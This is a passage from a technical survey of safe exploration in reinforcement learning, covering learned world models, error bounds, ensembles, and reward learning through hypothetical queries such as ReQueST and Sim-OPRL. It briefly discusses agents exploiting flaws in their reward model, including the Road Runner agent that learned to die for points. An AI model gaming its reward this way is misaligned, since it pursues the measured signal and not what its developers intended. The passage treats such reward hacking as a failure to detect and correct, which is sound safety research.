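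$$\left| J_{\text{model}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi) \right| \le R \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \left[ 1 - (1-\varepsilon)^t \right] \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With $R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the highest possible return is 100 and the sum in the middle is about 9. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the highest possible return is 1,000 and the sum is about 500, so the lemma allows the model to be wrong by half the highest possible return.

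For safe exploration, the weak point of the bound is its assumption that the model's error is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action. Developers can measure the average error on held-out recordings, but these cover the same states and actions as the training data. Elsewhere the error could be as high as 1, and with $\varepsilon = 1$ the bound would rule out almost nothing. The expected return is also an average, so a small error in it can hide a rare disaster.

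Planning makes errors in the model more harmful. Tran and Yu point out in *Second Thoughts* (2026) that the action sequence with the highest predicted return may score well because of an error in the model. The more alternatives the planner searches, the more likely it is to find such an error.

### What the 3D model got wrong

Rahtz and colleagues looked for faults in the model by feeding it the actions from held-back recordings and comparing the predicted video with the real one. They also controlled the model from a keyboard to try things the recordings might not contain, such as walking backwards off the cliff.

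In the predicted videos, apples appeared and disappeared as the agent moved around, and in some long predictions the whole scene dissolved into a jumble of colours. These faults made the videos harder for people to judge. They also disrupted the agent's planning, because the predicted reward fluctuated as the apples came and went.

The squared-error loss may explain some of the shimmering. Suppose that, given what the model has seen, there is a probability $p$ that an apple is in view. The image with the lowest expected squared error is then

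$$p \times (\text{image with apple}) + (1-p) \times (\text{image without apple}),$$

which shows a half-transparent apple when $p$ is one half. A model that could sample from several outcomes, like the one for the racing game, would not need to blend them.

In the dangerous blocks arena, the model also put blocks in arbitrary places if the red blocks were out of view in the first image. Including blocks was reasonable in one sense, since every such arena contains two, but a person would then be judging collisions with blocks that were really somewhere else. Rahtz and colleagues avoided the problem by starting the agent only where it could see the blocks, but a robot in a real building often has to start with some hazards out of sight.

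Wang and colleagues caution that realistic images can conceal errors about causes and physics. Viewers can tell that something is wrong when a scene blurs or dissolves, but a sharp video with the wrong outcome has no such visible flaw. These errors can be serious, as with the robot models that were trained mostly on successes and predicted success for failing actions.

### How much more data helps

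To find out how prediction quality depends on the amount of data, Rahtz and colleagues generated 100,000 trajectories by taking random actions in the simulated arena. They then trained 20 models for about 17 days each on different amounts of this data, keeping all other settings the same. They discarded one model because it failed to train properly.

The error on unseen trajectories fell smoothly as the dataset grew, roughly following a power law, in which each tenfold increase in data divides the error by the same factor. The first few thousand trajectories therefore reduced the error much more than the last few thousand. The authors judged that the improvement levelled off at around 100,000 trajectories. Even the model trained on the most data still produced some blurred apples and dissolving scenes, and they concluded that its architecture was probably the bottleneck.

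That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment didn't test it directly. All the models had the same architecture, so no larger model was tested, and no dataset had more than 100,000 examples. The 15,000 demonstrations had taken 160 person-hours, and at that rate 100,000 would take more than 1,000 person-hours. Collecting that many would have improved the predictions without removing the faults.

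### Training an agent entirely inside a model

Later work supports the view that better architectures were needed. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, an agent for Minecraft, a video game in which players dig up materials and turn them into tools. The agent learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, about 55 times as much as was recorded in the 3D arena. It then practised inside a model trained on these recordings and did not act in the game until the test.

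The test was to find a diamond in a randomly generated world, starting with nothing. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes, and no earlier agent had found any by learning from recordings alone. It made an iron pickaxe, a tool needed to get diamonds, in 29 per cent of episodes, compared with 11 per cent for an agent that started from a large pretrained vision-language model and imitated the recorded players.

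Hafner and colleagues also tested the model's predictions directly by having a human player attempt 16 tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat. The player completed 14. The best earlier model they tested allowed the player to complete only five. After the player placed a few blocks, that model tended to fill in large structures the player had never built.

Dreamer 4 limits accumulating errors differently from the 3D arena's model. Like many video generators, it starts each new frame from random noise and removes the noise in a few steps. Such networks often learn to predict the direction from the noise to the finished frame, but Hafner and colleagues found that this causes subtle errors that build up over a long video, so they trained theirs to predict the finished frame itself. On a standard measure of how much generated videos differ from real ones, the complete model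 scored 57, compared with 124 for a version that predicted the direction. They also add a little noise to the earlier frames that the model reads. The model was trained on noisy frames, so small flaws in its own output then do less harm.

The agent learned its skills partly from a selection of recordings in which players completed useful tasks. Hafner and colleagues did not train the model's predictions on that selection, because this could have made the predictions too optimistic.

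The model needed a record of the players' actions for only a small part of the video. With actions for 100 of the 2,541 hours, it achieved 85 to 100 per cent of the improvement that a full record brought, depending on the measure. In another test, the model had actions only for video of the game's ordinary landscape, and none for video of two very different regions. It still achieved 76 to 80 per cent of the improvement in those regions. Developers might therefore use existing videos of accidents to teach a model about dangers without recreating the accidents, although the experiment did not test this. Some footage of the unfamiliar places was necessary, since a model that had never seen one of the regions predicted it poorly.

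The model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes change without cause. The experiment measured success at the game and did not count accidents. The rewards came from logged game events instead of human judgements. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can learn long tasks inside a learned model, but it doesn't show that the agent would be safe.

### Video models for robots

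Errors also accumulate in robot models in the same way. The model that Bardhan and colleagues set out to improve generates video from three cameras in short clips, starting each clip from the previous one. Errors appeared within seconds. A bowl the robot was handling could turn into a shapeless blob, and the arm could drift away from the movements it was supposed to make.

Their remedy was to train the model on its own flawed output. The model first generates up to nine clips in a row, then 16 alternative continuations. A program compares each continuation with the real recording, and training favours the closer ones. In predictions of about 11 seconds, this reduced the error for the two outside cameras by 14 per cent. People who compared pairs of videos preferred the new model's video in 174 of 217 cases.

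A simpler method, in which the model continues its own flawed video and learns to reproduce the true recording, scored almost as well. The improvement may therefore come mainly from training on flawed video rather than from the exact algorithm. Both the original and the improved model still got worse as the videos grew longer. Training rewarded visual similarity but did not enforce physical laws. Because training needs a real recording for comparison, it cannot correct a model's prediction of a fall that nobody recorded.

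Forgetting is another source of error. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot approaching an obstacle that is hidden from view. If the model loses track of the obstacle, it predicts a clear path, and the robot may choose that path. *Mem-World* (2026) addresses such errors by storing earlier frames and retrieving the relevant ones for each new prediction. The paper describes long, consistent predictions across several cameras as underexplored.

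Other models have become better at predicting how the robot moves than how it affects objects. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* (2026) predicts video from a single image and a planned sequence of movements for two arms. It learns from robot recordings and from videos without recorded actions, as Dreamer 4 can. *DreamX-Phi 1.0* stresses that a prediction can show the arms moving correctly and still get the state of the object wrong.

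*Ropedia W0* (2026), a model for robots that move around and handle objects, has produced 32-second predictions, and a faster version runs for a minute in real time. Its predictions improved steadily as the developers added more video of people, and did not level off in the range they tested. However, its inputs describe only the movement of the camera and hands, not physical contact or how objects respond to it. Longer predicted videos therefore only partly help with safe exploration, because robots often do damage through contact, such as by crushing, dropping or hitting something.

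### Detecting unreliable predictions

Some predictions will be wrong, and it would help to know which ones. Wang and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about chance events from uncertainty due to the model's limits. More data could show what lies beyond an unexplored door, but it would not make the roll of a die predictable. The racing model's mixture can represent chance, but it may produce a confident but wrong prediction in an unfamiliar place. Running one model many times has the same weakness. Tran and Yu note that, in their own method, repeated runs show how much the predicted return varies by chance but do not reveal an error common to all the runs.

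An *ensemble* can detect some of these errors. Developers train several models on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. The predictions should be similar where data are plentiful, but often differ where data are scarce and the models have to extrapolate. A planner can then avoid or penalise actions for which the predictions differ. The racing game and 3D arena experiments each used a single dynamics model, so they had no such check. Reddy and colleagues did use an ensemble of reward models, but it shows only where the predicted judgements are uncertain.

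A short calculation shows what disagreement can and cannot reveal. Let $f_1, \ldots, f_N$ be the models' predictions of the next state, $\bar{f}$ their average and $y$ the true next state. Then

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_i - y \rVert^2 \;=\; \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert f_i - \bar{f} \rVert^2}_{\text{disagreement}} \;+\; \underbrace{\lVert \bar{f} - y \rVert^2}_{\text{shared error}}.$$

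Models that disagree strongly must be wrong on average, but close agreement doesn't guarantee that they are right, because they may share an error of any size. Nobody can calculate that error without knowing the true outcome.

Suppose that five models are trained on recordings in which the floor always continues. If the agent steps over an edge, all five predict that it will stay within a centimetre of floor level, while a real agent would fall ten metres. The variance of their predictions is at most 0.0001 square metres, but the squared error of each is about 100 square metres. Starting from different random weights does not help here, because none of the models has data on falls and the simplest extrapolation is the same for each. An ensemble would be more informative if at least one model had been trained on other data, such as video of falls recorded elsewhere.

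## Generating hypothetical behaviours worth asking about

A dynamics model can generate far more trajectories than anyone could judge. With only five possible actions per step, a 50-frame clip in the 3D arena could unfold in about $10^{35}$ ways, and most of the clips would show the agent wandering around the middle of the floor, where nothing is at stake. The developers therefore use an *acquisition function* to choose each *query*, the hypothetical behaviour they show a person for judgement. The function scores each trajectory by how useful a judgement of it would be.

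### What an answer is worth

Decision theory has an exact measure of usefulness. The *value of information* is the improvement in expected return from hearing the answer to a question before choosing a policy. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be the judgements so far, $y$ a possible answer about trajectory $\tau$, and $V_R(\pi)$ the expected return of policy $\pi$ if the true reward function is $R$. Then

$$\text{VOI}(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{y}\left[\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}, \tau, y\right]\right] - \max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[V_R(\pi) \mid \mathcal{D}\right].$$

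Suppose a robot can take a long route worth 0.5, or a short route worth 1 if it is safe and −10 if it is not. The developers think there is a 20 per cent chance that the short route is unsafe, so its expected value is $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 10 = -1.2$, and without further information the robot should take the long route. If a person can first tell the robot whether the short route is safe, it can take that route in the 80 per cent of cases where it is safe and the long route otherwise. The expected value then rises from 0.5 to $0.8 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, so the question is worth 0.4.

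Suppose there is also a remote corner that the robot has no reason to visit and that is equally likely to be neutral or unsafe. The answer about the corner is harder to guess than the answer about the short route, so it carries more information in the technical sense (0.69 nats, a unit based on natural logarithms, against 0.50). But the answer about the corner would not change what the robot does, so its value is zero.

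Nobody can compute this quantity in a realistic task. If a person labels each of the 50 steps in a clip as good, neutral or unsafe, there are $3^{50}$, or about $7 \times 10^{23}$, possible sets of labels. For every clip they might show, the developers would have to retrain the reward model and find the best policy again for each set.

The value of a question also depends on what people will answer later. Suppose the short route crosses two bridges, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. Learning about one bridge is worth nothing by itself, because even if it is safe, the other makes the route too risky. A program that evaluates one question at a time would therefore never ask about either bridge, even though learning about both is worth 0.32.

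Reddy and colleagues therefore replace the value of information with four scores that are quick to compute, each based on a different reason an answer might be useful.

### Four acquisition functions

*Disagreement* is the most direct substitute. ReQueST trains several reward models on the same judgements. Each of them assigns probabilities to the possible labels for a transition, the step from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$. Let $p_i(c)$ be the probability that model $i$ gives to label $c$, and $\bar{p}(c)$ the average over all $m$ models. The score of a transition is the average distance of the models from their mean, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

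$$u(s,a,s') = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{c} p_i(c) \log \frac{p_i(c)}{\bar{p}(c)}.$$

Adding this up over the transitions in a trajectory gives the acquisition function $J_u(\tau)$.

Take two models and two labels, safe and unsafe. One model predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), so the average is (0.5, 0.5). Each model is the same distance from the average, and the score is

$$0.9 \log \frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \log \frac{0.1}{0.5} = 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats}.$$

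If both models predict (0.5, 0.5), the average is the same but the score is zero, so the score separates disagreement from shared ambiguity. When the models disagree, at least one is wrong, and a label shows which. When both predict (0.5, 0.5), they may have learned that people label such a step inconsistently, in which case another label would add little.

Like any ensemble, the reward models can also all make the same mistake. If every judgement so far is about safe floor, the models may all predict that the trap is safe, and an acquisition function based on disagreement alone would never query it.

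*High predicted reward* is the second criterion. It uses the reward that the models predict on average, $\hat{r}$:

$$J_{+}(\tau) = \sum_{(s,a,s') \in \tau} \hat{r}(s,a,s').$$

The optimiser searches for the behaviour that the current reward model rates most highly, and a person then judges whether it is good. If it isn't, the search has found a way to hack the reward before any agent could exploit it. The finished agent will also look for the plan with the highest predicted reward, so this search is likely to find the kind of mistake that would do harm after deployment. It won't find mistakes that make a good state look mediocre, but those do less harm.

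*Low predicted reward* reverses the sign, $J_{-}(\tau) = -J_{+}(\tau)$. These queries are meant to find unsafe states, giving the reward model the examples it needs to recognise them. They also correct false alarms, because the person may find nothing wrong with a state for which the model predicts a very low reward. With rewards of 1 for good, 0 for neutral and −10 for unsafe, as in the navigation task, the search favours steps that might be unsafe. A step with a 90 per cent chance of being good and a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe has a predicted reward of −0.1, which is lower than that of a step that is certainly neutral.

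*Novelty* ignores the reward model and favours trajectories unlike those that people have already judged. One way to write such a score is

$$J_{n}(\tau) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{\tau' \in \mathcal{D}} e^{-d(\tau,\tau')},$$

where $d$ is the distance between two trajectories. If the only judged point in the navigation square is (0,0), a point at a distance of 0.1 scores −0.90 and the opposite corner, at a distance of 1.41, scores −0.24, so the optimiser picks the corner. Novelty can thus lead to a hazard about which all the reward models are confidently wrong. But most of what is unfamiliar is also unimportant, and the score cannot tell the difference.

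### Realistic and informative queries

The highest-scoring trajectory may be one that could never happen. ReQueST therefore combines the acquisition function with the probability of the trajectory under the learned models, and generates the query

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau).$$

Here $J$ is one of the four acquisition functions. The constant $\lambda \ge 0$ controls the trade-off between informativeness and realism. At $\lambda = 0$ only the acquisition function counts. As $\lambda$ grows, the trajectory has to start in a plausible state and follow the predicted dynamics more and more closely.

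On their project page, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues show how this affects queries in the racing game. With a setting that favours realism, the query with the highest predicted reward shows the car following the road round a bend, and the one with the lowest shows it leaving the road as fast as possible. The query on which the reward models disagree most shows the car driving to the edge of the road and slowing down, where one would expect the models to be unsure. The most novel query shows the car standing still.

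When the setting favours information, most of the videos show similar behaviour but look less realistic. The novelty query changes completely, with the car heading for the edge of the map, where the game draws only white. This is novel, but a judgement on it gives the reward model little information about driving.

The best setting of $\lambda$ differed between domains, as Leike and Reddy report. One reason is how well a person can judge an unrealistic query. In the navigation task a state is just a position, and the user can tell whether any position is inside the trap, however the agent got there. Realism is then of little use and mostly gets in the way. Suppose that the noise in the agent's movement has a standard deviation of 0.01 in each direction. A jump from (0,0) to (1,1) lands about 1.4 away from where the dynamics would put the agent, and this lowers the log-probability by about

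$$\frac{1.4^2}{2 \times 0.01^2} \approx 9{,}800.$$

With three labels, the disagreement score of a single transition cannot exceed $\log 3 \approx 1.1$. Any $\lambda$ above about 0.0001 would therefore rule out the jump, however much the reward models disagreed about the corner. The formula produces the free jumps in this task only when $\lambda$ is at or very near 0.

Images are different, because most combinations of pixels show nothing recognisable. A judgement on a smear of green and grey is close to arbitrary, and even a correct one may not carry over to the clear images the agent will meet. But a very high $\lambda$ restricts queries to what the dynamics model considers likely, which can exclude the hazards if the model was trained on safe demonstrations. Values of $\lambda$ can't be compared across domains, because their effect depends on the scale of the acquisition function, the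 length of the trajectory and the noise in the model, so developers have to tune $\lambda$ for each new environment. A simulated user who can label any image, however distorted, may make a lower value look better than it would be with real people.

### Optimising states or only actions

There are two ways to carry out the search, which engineers call *collocation* and *shooting*. In collocation, the optimiser adjusts the states and the actions freely:

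$$\max_{s_0, a_0, s_1, \ldots, a_{T-1}, s_T} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau).$$

The state $s_{t+1}$ does not have to match what the model predicts from $s_t$ and $a_t$. A deviation only lowers the score, by an amount that depends on $\lambda$. The optimiser can therefore place the last state inside the trap immediately, then adjust the earlier states to make the path there more plausible.

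In shooting, it chooses only the starting state and the actions, and the dynamics model computes the rest:

$$\max_{s_0, a_0, \ldots, a_{T-1}} \; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(s_0) \quad \text{with} \quad s_{t+1} = f_\phi(s_t, a_t).$$

Every such trajectory follows the model's predictions. If the noise in the dynamics has a fixed size, collocation approaches the same result when $\lambda$ becomes very large. All trajectories that follow the predictions exactly then have equally probable transitions, so the choice between them depends on the acquisition function.

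Shooting makes the search harder. The optimiser calculates how a small change to each action would alter the score (the gradient), then changes the actions in the direction that raises it. The effect of the first action on the last state passes through every prediction in between. If each step shrinks that effect by 5 per cent, less than 1 per cent of it is left after 100 steps, and the gradient contains almost no information about how the first action affects the last state. If each step enlarges the effect by 5 per cent, it grows more than 130-fold, and a tiny change to the first action greatly alters the end of the trajectory. Collocation avoids this because each state affects only its immediate neighbours in the formula, but the query may show something that is impossible according to the model.

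### The complete procedure

In outline, ReQueST works as follows.

1. Train the dynamics model, and a model of plausible starting states, on the recorded trajectories.
2. Start with several untrained reward models and an empty set of judgements $\mathcal{D}$.
3. For each of the four acquisition functions, generate the trajectory that maximises $J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$.
4. Show these trajectories to the person, who labels every transition, and add the labels to $\mathcal{D}$.
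5. Retrain the reward models on $\mathcal{D}$.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the person is satisfied with what the reward models predict.
7. Deploy an agent that plans with the dynamics model and the learned rewards.

Steps 3 to 6 need no contact with the real environment. Each round searches for weaknesses in the current reward models, so the queries change as the models improve. However, the loop needs a person to remain available and a new search after every round. In the 3D arena, where a search is slow and the judges are paid contractors, Rahtz and colleagues reduced the loop to two rounds.

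### The queries in the navigation task

The navigation task shows how the four kinds of query complement one another. Suppose the user has labelled a few points in the lower left of the square, some good because they lie in the goal and the rest neutral. The reward models make similar predictions near these points, but they have no labels in the upper right, and each extrapolates differently. The disagreement query will probably select a point there. If the models happen to agree that the upper right is harmless, the novelty query will still select a point there, because it is the part of the square furthest from any labelled point.

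Eventually a jump lands in the trap and the user labels it unsafe. The reward models may then overgeneralise and predict that everything further up and to the right is even worse. If so, the query with the lowest predicted reward jumps to the corner at (1,1), and the user labels it neutral. This correction matters because the agent will start the test in that corner, and if the models predicted that the corner was unsafe, the planner would have little basis for choosing a way out. Similarly, if the models predict a goal region that is too large, the query with the highest predicted reward lands outside the true goal, and the user's label corrects the boundary. Further disagreement queries then fall mostly along the boundaries of the trap and the goal, the only places where the labels are still uncertain.

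The agent does not move in the real training environment during any of this. According to Leike and Reddy, the resulting reward model accurately captured the boundaries of both the goal and the trap. The methods they compared it with missed the trap and got the extent of the goal wrong.

### Results of the 2020 experiments

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods adapted from earlier work, which query the user about real behaviour from the training environment. One queried random trajectories, and another queried the trajectories of an agent that pursued the reward it had learned so far. The users were programs that always gave the correct label, and the researchers ran each experiment with three random seeds.

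In the navigation test, the reward model trained by ReQueST detected all the unsafe states, and the agent never entered the trap. Leike and Reddy report that with the comparison methods, the agent crashed in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of episodes and its success rate stayed at about zero. The crash rate with ReQueST began at about 90 per cent, when the reward model had been trained on very few labels, and fell to zero as the number of queries grew. However, the agent reached the goal in only about 60 to 80 per cent of episodes, so it must sometimes have avoided the trap without reaching the goal.

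This clearly shows that a reward model can learn to detect a hazard the agent has never visited. It is weaker evidence for the rest of the method, because Reddy and colleagues had written the dynamics by hand and the queries could place the agent anywhere. Even a crude strategy would then find the trap. A trap with a radius of 0.15, for example, would cover 7 per cent of the square, and jumps to random points would hit it after about 14 attempts on average. The comparison methods could ask only about places an agent had reached by moving through the environment, so their failure shows the advantage of hypothetical queries in general but is little evidence about the four acquisition functions in particular.

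The racing game is a harder test because the dynamics model is learned and the states are images. ReQueST reached a reward of nearly 1,700 at its best, while the comparison methods stayed below 1,000. Its agent covered more new road and stayed off the grass better. Leaving the road does no real damage in the game, so the result shows little about preventing irreversible accidents.

There is also some doubt about using a simulated user with generated images. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, used the same game but chose real people over a simulated user because, they argue, the game's own reward program does not correspond to the world that the model generates. The program works from the true positions of the car and the track, but a generated image has only pixels, which may or may not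 look like a car on the grass.

Reddy and colleagues also tried the query method on classifying images of handwritten digits, a task that involves no sequence of actions. The model that generated the query images had been trained on the digits used in the test, so it could produce queries that resembled them. This is a considerable advantage in an experiment meant to measure how well a method handles unfamiliar images. Developers who deploy an agent in a new place will not usually have a generative model trained on data from that place.

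All these comparisons included a deliberate shift between training and test, such as the agent's move to the opposite corner of the square. Without a shift, ReQueST did no better than the comparison methods, and sometimes worse. If the agent will meet the same situations in the test as in training, it needs labels for ordinary training behaviour, and queries about distant corners waste the person's time. In that case, safety is the only reason to use ReQueST. That is reason enough where a mistake is dangerous, but developers should not expect the method to reduce the number of labels needed as well.

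The researchers ran ablations, experiments that left out some of the four query types, and found no fixed ranking. Which types were useful depended on the domain and on how many judgements the reward models had already learned from. This is partly to be expected. At the start, the reward models differ mainly because of their random initial weights, so their disagreement means little and novelty is a better guide. Later, most of the square or the track is familiar, and a search for high predicted reward can expose the specific errors that remain. A developer with a new task doesn't know in advance when these phases begin and end, which is an argument for using all four types and accepting that some queries will be wasted.

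### Choosing questions that could change the policy

The example of the remote corner showed that a question can be informative without affecting what the agent should do. Three of the four acquisition functions can produce such questions, since disagreement, low predicted reward and novelty can all lead to places that no sensible policy would visit. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024) designed Sim-OPRL (simulated offline preference-based reward learning), which asks only about behaviour that might turn out to be the best.

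Like ReQueST, it starts from recorded data and never acts in the real environment. The person compares two simulated trajectories and says which is better. Let $R_i(\tau)$ be the total reward that reward model $i$ predicts for a trajectory. The model then gives the probability that the person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ as

$$P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_i(\tau_1) - R_i(\tau_2))}}.$$

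Pace and colleagues train five reward models and five dynamics models, each on a different random selection of the data. They treat the two kinds of uncertainty in opposite ways. Where the reward is uncertain, the method is optimistic: a policy stays in the running if even one of the reward models considers it the best. Where the dynamics are uncertain, it is pessimistic and subtracts a penalty from the reward. The penalty is proportional to the largest disagreement between any two dynamics models about the next state,

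$$u_T(s,a) = R_{\max} \max_{i,j} \left\lVert T_i(\cdot \mid s,a) - T_j(\cdot \mid s,a) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. For each reward model $R_i$, the program finds the policy that maximises $R_i - w_T u_T$ inside the simulated environment, with $w_T$ setting the degree of caution. This yields five candidate policies. The program simulates all of them and picks the two trajectories about which the reward models disagree most,

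$$\max_{i,j} \left| P_i(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) - P_j(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2) \right|.$$

If one reward model gives a 90 per cent chance that the person will prefer the first trajectory and another gives 20 per cent, the pair of trajectories scores 0.7. The person's answer then counts strongly against at least one of the reward models, and so against the policy built on it. After the last question, the agent receives the policy that does best after penalties for both kinds of uncertainty.

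This division exists because a person's answer can resolve doubts about the reward but not about the dynamics. If a query led into a region where the dynamics models' predictions are unreliable, the person would be judging a situation that might never occur in that form, and the final policy would avoid the region anyway.

Pace and colleagues prove a bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best possible one, $\pi^*$. It holds with high probability and has the form

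$$V(\pi^*) - V(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \underbrace{H R_{\max} C_T \sqrt{\frac{k_T}{N_o}}}_{\text{dynamics}} \;+\; \underbrace{2\kappa \sqrt{\frac{k_R}{N_p}}}_{\text{reward}}.$$

Here $H$ is the length of an episode, $N_o$ the number of recorded transitions and $N_p$ the number of preferences. The terms $k_T$ and $k_R$ grow with the complexity of the models, and $\kappa$ depends on the formula that links rewards to preferences. The coefficient $C_T$ measures how poorly the recordings cover what the best policy would do. It is small if the recordings contain plenty of such behaviour and can be very large otherwise.

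Two consequences follow. Halving the reward term takes four times as many preferences, while the dynamics term does not shrink however many questions people answer. If $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall the developers will accept and $\varepsilon_T$ the part due to the dynamics, the number of preferences they need is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{(\varepsilon - \varepsilon_T)^2}.$$

Suppose the acceptable shortfall is 20 on a scale of 0 to 100. If the share due to the dynamics rises from 10 to 15, the share left for other errors falls from 10 to 5, and meeting that limit takes four times as many preferences. Poor data collection therefore worsens predictions and also requires more human time.

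The proof also shows why simulated trajectories make better questions than recorded ones. In an earlier method, OPRL, people compare trajectories from the dataset, and the bound multiplies the reward term by an extra coefficient that measures how well those trajectories cover the best policy. Sim-OPRL removes this coefficient because it generates the relevant behaviour itself. Pace and colleagues illustrate this with a five-state toy problem in which every recorded trajectory passes through the same bad state, so comparing two recordings reveals little about that state. A single comparison with a simulated trajectory that avoids the state shows that it matters.

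The experiments agree with the theory. The table gives the average number of preferences each method needed to get within 20 points of the best possible policy. The version of OPRL shown chooses the recorded pairs on which the reward models disagree most. The method in the last column is allowed to act in the real environment, so it is unsuitable for safe exploration but useful for comparison.

| Task | OPRL (recorded) | Sim-OPRL (simulated) | Acting in the real environment |
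|---|---|---|---|
| Five-state toy problem | 30 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 66 | 49 | 32 |
| Maze of four rooms | 53 | 41 | 25 |
| Simulated running robot | 71 | 50 | 36 |
| Sepsis treatment simulator | 642 | 225 | 75 |

The largest saving outside the toy problem came in the sepsis simulator, in which the agent decides at each of up to 20 steps whether to give antibiotics, a blood pressure drug and mechanical ventilation. The reward is 1 if the patient survives and −1 if they die. A doctor could plausibly compare two simulated courses of treatment, and Pace and colleagues point out that this also avoids showing real patients' records to the people giving preferences. However, no doctors took part in the experiment, because a program generated all the preferences from the true reward. The simulator also has only 1,440 states.

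Removing the pessimism about the dynamics, either from the final policy or from the simulated queries, made the results worse in the toy problem. So did replacing the most revealing pair of candidate policies with an arbitrary pair. For the running robot, Sim-OPRL needed 50 preferences when the recordings came from random actions, 36 when they came from a moderately skilled policy and 30 when they also included expert behaviour. In the toy problem, however, recordings of only perfect behaviour made learning harder again, because they were all the same.

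Pessimism can both help and hinder safe exploration. If the recordings are safe demonstrations, the dynamics models will often disagree about what happens beyond the edge of a cliff. The penalty then keeps the agent away, although nobody has told it that falling is bad. This is a sensible default, and ReQueST has no equivalent in its choice of queries. But the same penalty keeps the cliff out of the queries, so the reward models do not learn to recognise it. The agent's safety then depends entirely on disagreement between the dynamics models, which may all share the same error. ReQueST at least searches for behaviour with low predicted reward, in an attempt to show the danger to a person. The bound does not establish whether the penalty makes exploration safer overall, because it concerns only average return.

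### Other ways of producing queries

Researchers have also changed how the search works and what it may vary. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models* (2023) presents MoP-RL, which asks for preferences between trajectories from a learned dynamics model. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe MoP-RL as replacing the gradients with the cross-entropy method, a search that tries many action sequences, keeps the best and samples new ones similar to them. In one experiment, a simulated one-legged robot learned a backflip, which is hard to describe with a formula, with people's preferences as its only guide. The same dynamics model can serve several users with different preferences.

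Queries can vary the environment as well as the behaviour. Tung, Hayes and Roncone (2025), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning*, consider a delivery robot that must balance distance, time and safety. If one route on the map is both the shortest and the safest, everyone will choose it, and their answers won't show how they weigh distance against safety. Their method, CRED, therefore designs new maps along with the routes. It samples several reward functions from its current estimate, finds the best route under each, and asks people to rank the routes. A later version, *CRED* (2026), searches for the environment in which the comparison would be most informative. In tests on grid worlds and real street maps, the method improved the learned rewards, which also carried over to other environments. The approach suits hazards that are rare in the recordings,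 provided that the dynamics model is reliable in the generated environments.

Kazantzidis and colleagues remove the optimiser because, they argue, synthesising queries by gradients takes a lot of computation, especially for long clips, and makes the person wait through repeated rounds of searching and retraining. In their method, DROPJ, the person uses the arrow keys to drive the car inside the learned model for a few minutes, with instructions to explore and to visit unsafe states on purpose. The program then draws random pairs of clips from these drives, and the person chooses the better clip in each pair. In experiments with real users, DROPJ took much less computing time than other ways of generating clips, and in some cases the resulting agent also drove better.

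A person who understands the task can reach the interesting situations directly, which a gradient search may fail to do. But people will mostly demonstrate the dangers they already have in mind. They also produce all the clips before the reward model exists, so they cannot target its mistakes. A person would think of steering a car onto the grass, but probably not of the spot at the top of the screen where the agent in Road Runner learned to die for points. Finding that kind of loophole takes a search that starts from the reward model's predictions.

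## Asking people and learning what is unsafe

Once the optimiser has produced hypothetical behaviours, people judge them and the reward model learns from their answers. A person can label every step, draw a curve over the video, choose between two clips, or choose and give a reason. These formats differ in how long each answer takes and how much the reward model can learn about danger from it.

### Labels for single steps

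In the original version of ReQueST, the person labels each step good, unsafe or neutral. Reddy and colleagues give each label $c$ a fixed number $R_c$, which turns the reward models' average prediction $\bar{p}$ into a reward:

$$\hat{r}(s,a,s') = \sum_{c} \bar{p}(c \mid s,a,s') \, R_c.$$

These numbers determine how much risk the agent will accept. In the navigation task, with 1 for good and −10 for unsafe, a step has a positive predicted reward only if it is more than ten times as likely to be good as unsafe. In the racing game, the reward is 10 for a new stretch of road and −1 for leaving the road. A step with a 10 per cent chance of new road and a 90 per cent chance of grass has a predicted reward of $10 \times 0.1 - 0.9 = 0.1$, slightly more than staying on road the car has already covered. Reddy and colleagues chose these values to stop the car from driving too cautiously, and the added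 risk does no harm in a game.

A label directly identifies the unsafe step. Labelling is also quick. Kazantzidis and colleagues timed a real user on the racing game, who took 1.66 seconds per label on average. A clip of 50 images contains 49 steps, so labelling all of them takes about 80 seconds. However, labels don't show degree, so an agent one step from its goal gets the same "neutral" label as an agent on the far side of the room.

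### Curves drawn over a video

*Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning* (Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2019) introduced reward sketching for a real robot arm. The annotator moves the cursor along a timeline, which plays a video of the robot forwards or backwards, and draws a curve showing the robot's progress towards the goal at each moment. One person can annotate hundreds of frames per minute this way. Cabi and colleagues add that the technique does not suit every task. Walking, for example, repeats the same movements, so it is hard to say that one moment is further along than another.

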